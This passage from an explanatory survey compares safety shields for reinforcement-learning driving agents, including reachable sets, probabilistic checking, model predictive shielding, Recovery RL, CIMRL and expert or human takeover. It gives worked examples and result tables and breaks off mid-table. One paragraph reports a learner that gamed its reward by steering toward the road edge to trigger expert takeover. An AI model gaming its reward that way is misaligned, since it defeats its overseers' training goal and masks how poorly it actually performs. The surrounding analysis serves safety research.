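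- every position it could reach while staying in the lanes open to it, keeping to the speed limit and not reversing
- every position that leaves a safe distance to the learner's car, for those vehicles that have to keep one

The prediction is the overlap of the three sets. Each set is deliberately too large, so the overlap still contains every position the other vehicle could legally reach. For example, if the safe distance is 8 m, the prediction excludes another vehicle cutting in 5 m ahead of the car. When the program detects that a vehicle has broken one of the rules, it relaxes or drops the corresponding assumption.

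Suppose the speed limit at the junction is 14 m/s and the other vehicle can accelerate at 8 m/s². At full acceleration, it reaches the speed limit in half a second and the crossing point in 2.9 s. It would take 4 s to reach the crossing point at constant speed, and 3.3 s with the Honda-style margin.

The method also accounts for lane changes, which single-lane rules miss. A rule that assumes every vehicle ahead brakes fully predicts that each one will be further back in its own lane. In Wang and Althoff's highway example, after one second, this prediction no longer contains a vehicle that has changed lanes, but the reachable set does. They also used random actions to test an earlier shield that assumes full braking. The further ahead this shield planned, the more often the car crashed or left the road through its own fault. With reachable sets, this never happened at any planning length they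 tested.

#### Changing lanes on a highway

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, applied reachable sets to a learner that chooses whether to stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. For each choice, a planner computes a path of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. The choice passes if the path never touches a predicted region and the car finishes in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. As in Zoon's checker, the braking is included only to check that the car can still reach safety. If no choice passes, a verified cruise controller takes over.

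The traffic came from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways, divided into scenes of about 12 seconds. Krasowski and colleagues removed one vehicle from each scene, put the learner's car in its place and set the removed vehicle's final position as the goal. They trained two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier states and one without. With the safety check, neither kind caused a collision in training or testing, but both reached the goal less often than networks trained without the check.

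The networks missed their goals mainly in dense traffic, where the predicted regions of the surrounding vehicles leave very little free road. Speed contributed little, since the average speeds of all the networks were almost the same as those of the human drivers they had replaced.

The check would have been even stricter with more cautious assumptions about reaction time and braking. Krasowski and colleagues calculate safe distances for a car that reacts in 0.32 s and for vehicles that can all brake at 11.5 m/s², which requires a dry road and good tyres. Two vehicles travelling at 25 m/s then need a gap of only 8 m, compared with 56 m in the earlier RSS example, which assumed a response time of 1.5 s and gentler braking. The study warns against setting limits so narrow that the prediction misses real behaviour or so wide that the check becomes useless.

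The networks also came to depend on the safety check. When Krasowski and colleagues switched it off after training, the two networks collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenes, compared with about 1% for networks trained without it. The networks trained with the check had never encountered a dangerous situation, so they had not learned how to get out of one.

#### Crossing a junction in town

In town, the check also has to handle crossing traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) runs two checks and allows only the actions that pass both.

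The lane check uses a *braking set*, which contains every combination of position and speed at which the car obeys the speed limit and keeps a safe distance from the vehicles ahead. For a lane change, the car also has to fit safely between the vehicles in the new lane.

The junction check identifies *conflict zones*, the stretches of road where another vehicle's possible routes cross the car's own. It calculates the earliest time the other vehicle could enter each zone and treats the zone as closed from then on, because the vehicle might stop there. The car's planned path, which includes an emergency manoeuvre, has to avoid every closed zone. The manoeuvre is either full braking to a standstill or full acceleration out of the junction followed by braking.

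In the example, the zone closes after 2.9 s. If the car set off at 1 m/s² and kept accelerating at that rate, it would take 3.7 s to clear the zone, which is too long. The check still allows this acceleration for the 0.4 s until the next decision, because the car could then accelerate fully and be clear 1.7 s after setting off. This assumes that the car can accelerate at 8 m/s², the value used in the study. Most cars can't accelerate that hard, since it means reaching 100 km/h in about 3.5 s, so an ordinary car would need a lower value and would have to wait more often.

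Krasowski and colleagues tested the method on drone recordings of three junctions in Aachen. They left out pedestrians and cyclists and took the exact positions of all vehicles from the recordings. They also left out a fourth, more complicated junction, where the shielded car mostly stopped because the check did not account for signs and traffic lights.

The table combines highway and town results from test scenes not used in training. It includes only collisions for which the researchers held the learner's car responsible.

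| Test | Collisions without the check | Collisions with it | Goal reached without the check | Goal reached with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, network with memory | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Highway, network without memory | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
| Aachen, Bendplatz (four roads) | 4.1% | 0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| Aachen, Frankenburg (four roads) | 7.2% | 0% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| Aachen, Heckstraße (T-junction) | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0% | 28.8% |

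In town, the junction check causes most of the drop in success rate. When Krasowski and colleagues used the lane check alone, the car reached its goal more often than the unshielded car at both four-road junctions (75.8% and 54.6%) and slightly less often at the T-junction (71.2%), but it still collided in 1.9% to 4.6% of scenes. With the junction check alone, the success rate was lower than the unshielded car's at all three junctions, and the car collided in 2.4% to 4.9% of scenes. Collisions fell to zero only when the car used both checks.

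The junction check is so strict partly because it ignores right of way. A vehicle that should give way to the car can still close the conflict zone, so the two may end up waiting for each other. Krasowski and colleagues expect that adding urban traffic rules would reduce this over-caution, but each rule adds an assumption about what drivers will do.

### What legal safety leaves out

Like RSS, the methods in the Munich studies guarantee only legal safety, so other road users can still hit the car. When Wang and Althoff tested their shield with random actions, 11.5% of the scenes ended in a collision that they attributed to another vehicle.

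That figure is hard to interpret because recorded traffic doesn't react. If the learner's car brakes where the original human driver did not, the vehicle behind keeps following its recorded path and may hit the car, whereas a real driver would usually brake. The recordings can therefore show whether a check stops the car from causing collisions, but they give a poor estimate of how often others would hit it. Zoon's target of zero collisions remains untested here.

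Computing time is a more practical obstacle. In the highway study, an average training step took 5.46 s with the check and 0.112 s without it, because the program had to plan and test a path for every action instead of only the chosen one. The shielded networks needed one million steps and the unshielded ones three million, but training with the check still took 16 times as much computing time.

Wang and Althoff's later shield handles continuous steering and acceleration. It also computes the car's own reachable set, removes everything that other road users might occupy, and searches for the safe path closest to the one the learner proposed. This took 473 milliseconds on average, which is slightly too slow for a real car because the car makes a new plan every 400 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect to speed it up by removing the Python parts of the program.

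### Calculating the chance of getting through safely

A reachable set doesn't account for likelihood, so an unlikely burst of acceleration by another road user prevents the car from proceeding just as an ordinary approach does. Probabilistic model checking weights each possibility by its probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, with one other car, one pedestrian or both.

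The method needs a model that gives the probability of every next state. In this study, pedestrians walk at about 1 m/s with random changes, and the other car follows simple priority rules with random variations in acceleration. When no pedestrian or car is present, Bouton and colleagues cautiously assumed a 70% chance that one would appear at the next time step. They divided the road into steps of 2 m and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s to make the number of states finite.

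The program then calculates P(s, a), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without a collision if the car takes action a in state s. It starts with 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, and repeats the following update until the values stop changing:

P(s, a) ← sum over all next states s′ of [ probability of s′ × highest P(s′, a′) ]

This calculation has the same structure as the Bellman update for Q-values, with the chance of safe arrival in place of the reward. Because the program has the whole model, it can do the calculation before the car has driven.

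Suppose there is a 1% chance that the approaching driver speeds up when the car sets off. The car is certain to get through if the driver doesn't speed up, and has a 98% chance if the driver does. The value of setting off is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.9998. Bouton and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9999, so the check masks this action. If the 98% were 99.5%, the value would be 0.99995 and the action would pass. If no action passes, the car takes the one with the highest value.

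To test the check by itself, Bouton and colleagues let a car choose at random among the allowed actions. It had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. That is strong evidence for safety early in training, when a learner's choices are close to random. With both a pedestrian and another car on the road, the policies compared as follows:

| Policy | Collision rate | Average time steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
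| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Learner without the check | 0.96% | 22 |
| Learner with the check | 0% | 28 |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0% | 87 |

The shielded learner was mildly over-cautious, needing about a quarter more time than the unshielded one. When there was only a pedestrian to avoid, it was faster (17 steps compared with 23).

#### Why the threshold is weaker than it looks

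Completing 10,000 runs without a collision doesn't confirm that the probability of avoiding one is 0.9999 per run. If the true collision risk were one in 10,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no collisions in that many runs. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce a collision, although getting the same result in all three scenarios adds some support.

The guarantee also has a gap, because the value P(s, a) assumes that the car always takes the safest available action after a. In fact, the learner may pick any action above the threshold at each decision, and each choice can add up to 0.0001 to the risk. Over 28 decisions, the total could reach 0.28%, or 28 times the stated limit. Bouton and colleagues' claim that the trained policy inherits the guarantee is therefore too strong.

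The random policy's results suggest that limiting the risk of each decision, rather than of the whole journey, did little harm in practice. The policy took 87 steps on average, so the threshold alone would have permitted as many as 87 collisions in 10,000 runs, but there were none. Most allowed actions in the model were probably much safer than the threshold required. A designer who needs a limit for a whole journey could divide it by the largest possible number of decisions, but this would make the system more over-cautious.

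#### More road users and imperfect sensors

The table of probabilities grows quickly with the number of road users. A junction with one other car and one pedestrian has about 23 million states at this level of detail. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues computed that table once, before training, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019). For busier scenes, they divided the traffic into groups of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle that blocks the view, looked up the safety of each action for every group, and kept the lowest value for each action.

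Each lookup is fast, but the number of groups to look up rises with traffic. With decisions every 0.1 s, their program fell behind real time once there were more than seven cars and one pedestrian. They suggest deciding less often or looking up several groups at once.

Bouton and colleagues warn that taking the lowest value could make the car too cautious in a crowd. It can also make the check too lenient. Suppose that after setting off, the car can avoid one vehicle only by speeding up and another only by braking. Setting off looks safe for each group separately, but no single response avoids both vehicles. The true chance of getting through can be much lower than the lowest value in the table, so the guarantee for a single group doesn't extend to the whole scene.

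The same study added sensor noise, false detections and buildings that hid approaching traffic. Five neural networks estimated where the other road users were, including those out of sight, and the safety check used these estimates. The program always assumed that one more unseen car and pedestrian might appear. The shielded learner had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. In the busiest scene, it was about as fast as the unshielded learner, which took half as long to cross as the hand-written rules. However, the table of probabilities was computed for perfect sensors, so the only evidence that the method works with noisy ones comes from the simulations. The networks also trained on data from the same simulator.

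### Newer probabilistic shields

The three recent methods below make such shields easier to build, limit accumulated risk, or work without a full model. None has yet been tested in realistic traffic.

The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* builds on *Tempest*, a program that computes probabilistic shields from a written model. For every state and action, Tempest calculates the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the learner then behaves as safely as possible, and compares that risk with a chosen limit. Because each calculation assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, small risks can add up over many decisions, as they can in the junction study.

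The main addition for traffic is the option to replace probabilities with an opponent who always makes the most dangerous move the model allows. At the junction, the designer would no longer have to estimate how often drivers speed up, because the program would treat them as doing so whenever that is worst for the car. This approach combines the calculation used by Bouton and colleagues with a worst-case assumption like the one behind reachable sets, and is likely to make the car more hesitant. Someone still has to write the model in a specialised language.

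*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses accumulating risk directly. The learner starts each episode with a budget for total expected cost, and the program tracks how much is left. A neural network called the cost critic estimates the lowest cost that can follow each action. If the learner's choice would exceed the budget, the shield sometimes substitutes the safest action, often enough to bring the average cost back within the budget.

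For example, suppose the remaining budget is 0.002 expected collisions. The learner's preferred action would lead to 0.005, and the safest action would lead to 0.001. Ignoring discounting, the shield makes the car take the safest action three times out of four, since 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.002.

ProSh needs no model of the road, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the cost critic is. The expected cost is at most

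starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ (delta) is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. If γ is 0.99 and the largest error is only 0.001 collisions, the second term is 0.2, a hundred times the remaining budget in the example. Early in training, the error may be far larger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, such as steering a small wheeled robot around hazards. It mostly stayed within its average cost limits during training, with occasional small violations. An average limit suits such tasks better than traffic.

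*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the safety of whole manoeuvres, called *options*, instead of single actions. An option might be "drive to the next junction on the left". The designer supplies rules that give the probability that each step is safe. The probability that the whole manoeuvre is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, averaged over the ways the manoeuvre might unfold. For example, ten steps that are each 99% safe make a manoeuvre that is about 90% safe. A neural network learns the manoeuvre probabilities from experience, so the method doesn't need a model of how the traffic moves.

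The shield then multiplies the learner's preference for each manoeuvre by its estimated safety. If the learner gives equal preference to two manoeuvres estimated to be 90% and 10% safe, it chooses the more dangerous one 10% of the time. Unsafe manoeuvres become rarer but remain possible, so the shield does not provide the kind of guarantee Zoon wants.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. On a map where the car sometimes repeated its previous move by mistake, it broke the safety rules 75% less often than with a shield that looked only one step ahead, and 98% less often if the network had learned its safety estimates beforehand. Learning those estimates beforehand also requires driving experience, which would have to come from a simulator or another safe source. Ascari and colleagues leave tests in CARLA to future work.

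### The methods compared

The entries on over-caution use each study's own measure, so they don't allow an exact ranking.

| Method | Model needed | Computing cost | Guarantee | Over-caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with margins (Isele and colleagues) | Constant speeds, with margins fitted to recorded errors | Low | A loose limit on the probability of error, if other drivers are not hostile | More turns ran out of time as training went on |
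| Reachable sets (Krasowski and colleagues; Wang and Althoff) | Road map, traffic rules and physical limits of vehicles | High during driving: about 0.47 s per plan in the latest version | The car causes no collision if others stay within the modelled rules and limits | Goals reached fell by 8 to 22 percentage points on highways and 19 to 46 at junctions |
| Probabilistic model checking (Bouton and colleagues) | Probabilities for every movement | High before training, low during driving | A risk limit for each decision, if the model is right | About a quarter more time to cross with a car and a pedestrian present |
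| Tempest | A written model with probabilities or an opponent | High before training, low during driving | A risk limit for each decision, if the model is right | Not measured on driving |
| ProSh (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | None | Training of extra neural networks | A limit on average cost, plus an allowance for the critic's errors | Lower reward than less safe methods in some robot tasks |
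| Option shielding (Ascari and colleagues) | Safety rules for single steps and a list of manoeuvres | Training of an extra neural network | None, although unsafe manoeuvres become rarer | Little in the grid city, where the car still learned the best safe routes |

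## Building the model that proposes a safe action

On a single lane, full braking is the simplest safe action, but a car that brakes fully whenever the shield overrides its action makes slow progress and learns little about handling those situations. Designers have therefore tried other sources of safe actions: a formula for following another car, a stored emergency plan, a second policy trained to get out of danger, and an expert driver who can take over.

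### A car-following rule

Zoon uses the Intelligent Driver Model, an existing formula that calculates a following car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap d and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d\*/d)² ]

d\* = d₀ + τv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the desired speed, a the maximum acceleration (3 m/s²) and b the full braking deceleration (8 m/s²). The desired gap d\* is the sum of a minimum distance d₀, the distance the car covers in τ (tau) seconds, and an extra amount if the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets is close to zero and the car accelerates towards v₀. When the gap is shorter than d\*, that term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

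Zoon set d₀ to 30 m and τ to 4 s, which are very cautious values. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s and the desired speed is 25 m/s, d\* is 70 m. The car then holds its speed at a gap of about 71 m, brakes at 6.3 m/s² at 40 m, and brakes fully below about 37 m, but the braking-distance check would let it hold its speed at any gap above 31.25 m. The caution was partly deliberate, because Zoon wanted a proposer that was certainly safe but left the learner something to improve.

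The formula fails when the car is already too close to the vehicle ahead for its speed. At 20 m/s and 20 m behind a stationary vehicle, it requires about 170 m/s² of braking, but the car can manage only 8 m/s². This can't happen in a single lane if the car starts with enough room and follows the formula, but another driver can cause it at any moment by cutting in. The formula also assumes that the car responds continuously, while Zoon's car decides only every 1.5 seconds. The 4-second time gap more than covers that delay.

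### How far the learner may depart from the proposal

Zoon's *Safe Initial Policy Shield* is the shield mentioned earlier that gives the learner more freedom as the danger falls. The permitted departure from the proposal is ρ (rho, here unrelated to the response time in RSS). It is zero up to a critical gap and covers every action from a safe gap upwards. The two gaps are

d_crit = 10 + v²/2b

d_safe = 10 + T(v + aT/2) + (v + aT)²/2b

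where T is the 1.5-second time step and 10 m is the buffer. The critical gap is just long enough for full braking. The safe gap is long enough for one step at full throttle and full braking after it. Between the two, ρ grows in a straight line:

ρ = 10 · (d − d_crit) / (d_safe − d_crit)

If the eleven pedal settings are numbered from 0 (full brake) to 10 (full throttle), with 5 as coasting, the learner may use any setting from 0 up to the proposed one plus ρ. The range has no lower limit because braking harder never makes a collision with the vehicle ahead more likely. If the setting the learner ranks highest is above the range, the shield replaces it with the one it ranks highest within the range.

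Zoon argues that the permitted action can never differ enough from the proposed one to be unsafe. The example car is a counterexample under Zoon's own checker. At 10 m/s, the critical gap is 16.25 m and the safe gap is 41.5 m. At a gap of 30 m, the formula proposes full braking and ρ is 5.4, so the shield allows coasting. If the car coasts, again assumed to mean holding its speed, it covers 15 m and has 15 m left. The braking-distance check requires 16.25 m, so it rejects the action.

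The error comes from the straight line. Coasting is halfway up the list of pedal settings, so the shield allows it when the car has half the extra room that full throttle needs. But coasting for one step takes 15 m more than braking at once, and full throttle takes 25.3 m more, so coasting needs 59% of the extra room, and 68% at 30 m/s.

At 10 m/s this does no harm, because the car still stops 8.75 m short of where the vehicle ahead was, but the shortfall grows with speed. The table shows what happens if the proposal is full braking, the learner coasts at the shortest gap where the shield allows it, and the car then brakes fully.

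| Speed | Critical gap | Safe gap | Shortest gap for coasting | Gap left after coasting | Stopping distance | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 16.3 m | 41.5 m | 28.9 m | 13.9 m | 6.3 m | 7.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 35.0 m | 80.9 m | 57.9 m | 27.9 m | 25.0 m | 2.9 m |
| 30 m/s | 66.3 m | 132.8 m | 99.5 m | 54.5 m | 56.3 m | −1.7 m |

Above about 26 m/s, the buffer is used up and the shield can allow a crash. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s is 145 m from a stationary queue. The shield allows every action, and the car coasts until it is 100 m away. At that distance ρ is just above 5, so the car may coast again, to 55 m. The shield now requires full braking, but the car needs 56.25 m to stop and hits the queue at about 4.5 m/s. A real car would lose some speed while coasting and might just stop in time.

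The buffer also has to cover the lengths of the vehicles. If d is measured between the cars' centres, two cars 4.7 m long take up 4.7 m of the buffer, and the rest is used up at about 16 m/s. The car had no collisions with this shield in CARLA, but Zoon's traffic was slow, so the experiment gives no evidence about motorway speeds.

Calculating the distance each pedal setting needs would remove the error. The shield would then contain the braking-distance check, and the car-following formula would matter only when no other action passed.

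### Making a checker out of a proposer

*Model predictive shielding* turns that repair into a general method. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, lets the learner act only if the fallback controller could still rescue the car afterwards. At each decision, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the learner's action would lead to.
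2. From that state, it simulates the fallback controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated car comes to rest safely without a collision on the way, the state is *recoverable* and the shield allows the learner's action.
4. Otherwise, the real car carries out the fallback controller's action now.

For the car approaching the queue at 30 m/s, the shield would simulate coasting from 100 m to 55 m away, followed by full braking. The simulated car hits the queue, so the real car brakes at once. It would stop 43.75 m short if it kept braking, but the learner regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the safety check again.

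The safety proof uses the same induction as the proof for Zoon's braking-distance check, which is a special case where the fallback is full braking and a formula replaces the simulation. The simulation works for any fallback controller, including ones too complicated for a formula.

The check also takes little computation. The time needed to prove in advance that a controller is safe from every possible state can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Bastani's method checks only the state the car is about to enter, which takes at most N simulated steps. If the check doesn't finish in time, the shield can treat the action as unsafe and use the fallback.

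Bastani suggests that a car's fallback may simply "slam the brakes". A walking robot has no such simple way to stop without falling, so Bastani proposes training its fallback by reinforcement learning. The training starts from states that the main policy reaches and rewards the robot for coming to rest. A badly trained fallback doesn't make the robot unsafe, because the shield simulates the fallback before relying on it. However, a worse fallback fails more of these simulations, so the shield overrides more of the main policy's actions.

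All of this holds only if the simulation is accurate. Bastani assumes that the robot moves exactly as predicted and detects every obstacle accurately, and tests the method on a cart balancing a pole. In traffic, the shield would also have to predict how other drivers will move, for example with the reachable sets from the previous section.

Later versions relax the assumption that the system's movement can be predicted exactly. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems that move partly at random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses data to learn how the system moves, with a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Its shield simulates a region of possible states instead of a single path, and allows an action only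 if the fallback would very probably bring the system back to a known safe set within N steps. Safety is therefore guaranteed only with high probability, and only if the uncertainty estimates are right.

### Storing an emergency plan

A fallback controller has to work out a new action in every state, whereas a stored emergency plan is a fixed sequence of actions that the shield has already checked. Before the car carries out the learner's action, a planner looks for a plan that would bring the car to safety afterwards. If it finds one, the car takes the action and stores the plan. If the planner finds no new plan at the next decision, the car carries out the stored one.

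For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a 40 m gap is about to coast. The planner confirms that the car could then brake fully and stop with 18.75 m left, and stores the plan "brake fully until stationary". If the next check fails or takes too long, the car starts braking. The set-based lane-change shield described earlier uses this principle by adding full braking to the end of every path.

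Bastani describes a closely related method called model predictive safety certification. It looks for a safe plan from the state that the learner's action would lead to, and if none exists, it uses the plan for the current state instead. Researchers have mostly applied it to systems with linear equations of motion, where planning is fast. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* also keeps a backup that is already under way as long as the next state is recoverable, and prepares a new one only when it isn't.

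A stored plan must be safe through its last step, for every movement of the traffic that the model allows, and it must end somewhere the car can stay, which rules out stopping on a railway crossing. The plan also depends on the predictions available when the planner made it. If a vehicle cuts in 8 m ahead, a plan that needed 10 m is no longer safe, and by then the planner may not be able to find another. Shields of this kind therefore depend more on cautious predictions than a driver who reacts to each new event does.

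### Choosing the best of several safe actions

Full braking is often a poor choice even when it is safe. At 10 m/s with a 40 m gap, the braking-distance check rejects full throttle but would allow a throttle setting of 0.8. A shield that replaces full throttle with full braking slows the car unnecessarily. In heavier traffic, the car may stop when it could have driven around an obstacle.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss as *recovery regret*. It is the gap between the best return the car could get from a state and the return it gets if it takes the fallback action first and acts perfectly afterwards, averaged over the states the car visits and counted only where the shield steps in. To reduce it, they add a planner. When the learner's action fails the check, the planner searches several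 sequences of n actions and picks the one with the highest

reward over the next n steps + γⁿ · Q(last state, last action)

The ordinary fallback must be able to recover the car from every state in the plan. The learner's Q-value estimates the rewards beyond the planner's horizon. The car carries out the first action and plans again at the next step. If the planner finds no plan, the car uses the ordinary fallback, so a bad plan wastes time without making the car less safe.

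Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with a good enough planner and unlimited search, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ. This guarantee is weak for short plans. With γ = 0.95 and the five-step horizon used in the experiments, the bound is only about a quarter lower than with no planning.

The experiments are better evidence for the planner. They covered 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles, such as a rotating wall with a small opening. In those eight tasks, the study's results average 21 interventions per episode with the planner and 90 with ordinary model predictive shielding, which matches the 76% reduction it reports. (Its text also gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which don't fit the results for the separate tasks.) In the hardest task, with two thick rotating walls, the ordinary fallback kept pushing the robot back from the first opening. Most robots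 with that fallback never got past the opening, even at the end of training, while those with the planner learned to reach the goal.

With unoptimised Python code, planning took 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened. That would fit into Zoon's 1.5-second time step but not into the 0.1 seconds that some driving systems allow. The search also grows exponentially with the horizon. The method requires a perfect, deterministic model of everything that moves, which Banerjee and colleagues consider a limit on real-world use.

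#### A shield that rehearses the next few steps

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses the learner's memory for the same purpose. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that records how the environment responds to actions and uses these records for extra, simulated training. The shield checks whether the learner's current policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it doesn't, the shield copies the Q-values of all states within reach and updates the copy through simulated training, replacing every unsafe action with a safe one. The copied values then come to reflect what the car can achieve with the shield switched on. The car takes the best action according to the updated copy, subject to a final safety check.

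The copy is temporary because the obstacle may be temporary too. If the learner changed its permanent Q-values every time a gate was closed, it might keep avoiding the gate after it had opened.

Jin and colleagues tested this in grid worlds of 36 or 49 cells. In one test, they blocked the route that the learner had practised. A shield that could only stop the learner left it stuck permanently in front of the obstacle. With N = 1, the new shield found a way round, and its paths were on average 6% longer than the best possible ones. Looking two steps ahead reduced the excess length to 5%, but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. In a second test, a gate opened at the third time step, and the stopping shield did best because waiting was the right decision.

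Traffic would be much harder to handle. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that had to avoid all 25 cells would have few safe actions left to compare. Jin and colleagues therefore do not claim optimality for moving obstacles.

### Learning both models from experience

All the proposers so far need someone to write down how the car moves or how it should react. *Recovery RL* instead learns both a checker and a proposer from data. It comes from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, who developed it for robots. Its checker estimates the risk of an action with an equation much like the Bellman update:

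Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · average of Q_risk(s′, a′)

The cost c is 1 if the current state breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. If the estimated risk is above a limit ε_risk, a *recovery policy* takes over from the learner. This policy is the proposer, a second learner trained only to make Q_risk as low as possible.

The discount factor γ_risk makes the checker underestimate the risk of distant accidents. With γ_risk = 0.8, a crash that is certain to happen three decisions from now has a risk of 0.51, and one that is certain to happen in six decisions has a risk of 0.26. If the limit is 0.3, the checker accepts an action that leads to the second crash, even though nothing can prevent that crash. A γ_risk closer to 1 reduces the problem, but the designer still has to choose both γ_risk and the limit by trial and error.

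Both models have to learn from accidents. To spare the robot most of them, Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained the models on recorded safety violations, such as a robot being deliberately steered into the nearest wall. For a task in which a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results. The method performed much worse without this pretraining. A car would need recorded crashes, which could come from a simulator or from test vehicles hitting soft targets.

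In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it achieved three times as many. The robots still committed violations during training, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did. The checker had detected the danger, but the proposer either took over too late or could not get the robot out of it. Model predictive shielding would have simulated the recovery first, but Recovery RL has no trusted model to simulate it with.

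#### The driving version

In *CIMRL*, Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) adapted the method at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles. A separate program, trained on human driving, suggests a set of paths for the next few seconds, and the learner chooses among them rather than choosing pedal settings. This keeps the choices close to what a human driver might do and lets engineers add hand-written emergency plans to the set.

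The checker estimates the risk of every path. If any path's risk is below the limit, the learner chooses among the safe paths. Booher and colleagues explain on Nuro's website that the shield removes the unsafe paths and scales up the probabilities of the rest. For example, if three safe paths had probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, these become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. If no path is safe, the recovery policy chooses the path with the lowest estimated risk.

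Collisions are rare, so there are few examples for training the risk estimate. After a collision, CIMRL updates the estimate for many earlier steps at once instead of one step at a time. It also lowers the value of risky paths before their risk reaches the limit, so that the car doesn't switch abruptly between aggressive and overly cautious driving.

The company tested CIMRL in Waymax, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The car collided in 16.8% of scenes, compared with 41.3% when it followed the most likely suggested path and 18.0% for a standard learner without suggested paths. It left the road in 21.7% of scenes, compared with 14.2% for the path generator alone. On 30,000 particularly difficult scenes from Nuro's collection, the car collided about 18% less often than with pure imitation and got stuck about 45% less often. These percentages assume that the published results are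 relative to the imitation policy, which scores 100 for both problems. When the suggested paths included hand-written plans, the car got stuck 83% less often, but collisions fell by only 12%.

The recorded vehicles don't react to the car, so some of these collisions would not happen on a road. Even so, the results are far from Zoon's zero collisions, and CIMRL's risk limit does not guarantee safety. Booher and colleagues trained CIMRL entirely in simulation, where crashes harm no one. They then ran it on Nuro's vehicles on public roads, but report no collision figures from those drives.

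### Letting an expert take over

A driving instructor acts as both checker and proposer, watching the pupil, deciding when to intervene, and then showing what to do. Nobody has to write down what counts as safe, but the instructor must notice danger early enough and handle it correctly every time.

#### A trained program as the expert

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, the expert is a driving program that Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) had already trained. It returns an action and the probability density it would assign to any other action. The shield allows the learner's action if the expert assigns it a density of at least η (eta), and otherwise carries out the expert's action. An expert that rarely acts unsafely should seldom assign a high density to an unsafe action.

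From this they derive a limit on the expected number of unsafe events in training, with later events discounted:

ε/(1 − γ) · ( 1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ) )

Here ε is the probability that the expert takes an unsafe action at any step, and K measures how wide a range of actions the shield can allow. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the limit is 12,000 times ε. An expert that made one mistake in 10,000 steps would have a limit of 1.2 unsafe events, which is a weak guarantee. The limit rises with ε, so the shield's safety depends on how safe the expert is.

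The experiment took place in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The learner drove for 200,000 steps, or about 11 hours, with almost no collisions. In tests on new roads without the expert, it reached its destination in 85% of attempts, compared with 86% for the expert. When Peng and colleagues used experts that succeeded only 60% or 30% of the time, training involved more collisions and the learner drove worse afterwards.

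The expert was itself trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, without a guardian. The method therefore moves the crashes to the expert's training, which is useful if that stage takes place in a simulator and the next one on a real road.

The learner can also exploit the expert by causing interventions if it is rewarded for the expert's good driving. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit on how often the expert could intervene, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, which made the expert take over. Without the expert, it never reached its destination.

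#### A person at the wheel

HACO, the successor to that method, replaces the program with a human. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had a person watch the simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel and take over when it seemed necessary. The learner receives no reward for driving, but learns to prefer the person's actions to its own overruled ones and to avoid interventions.

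The table compares HACO with two earlier methods that let a person take over, and with two versions of a standard learner that drove without supervision. One version had a penalty for collisions in its reward, and the other had a limit on the number of collisions. Violations are collisions with vehicles or obstacles, counted over all of training.

| Method | Violations in training | Training steps | Success on new roads |
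|---|---|---|---|
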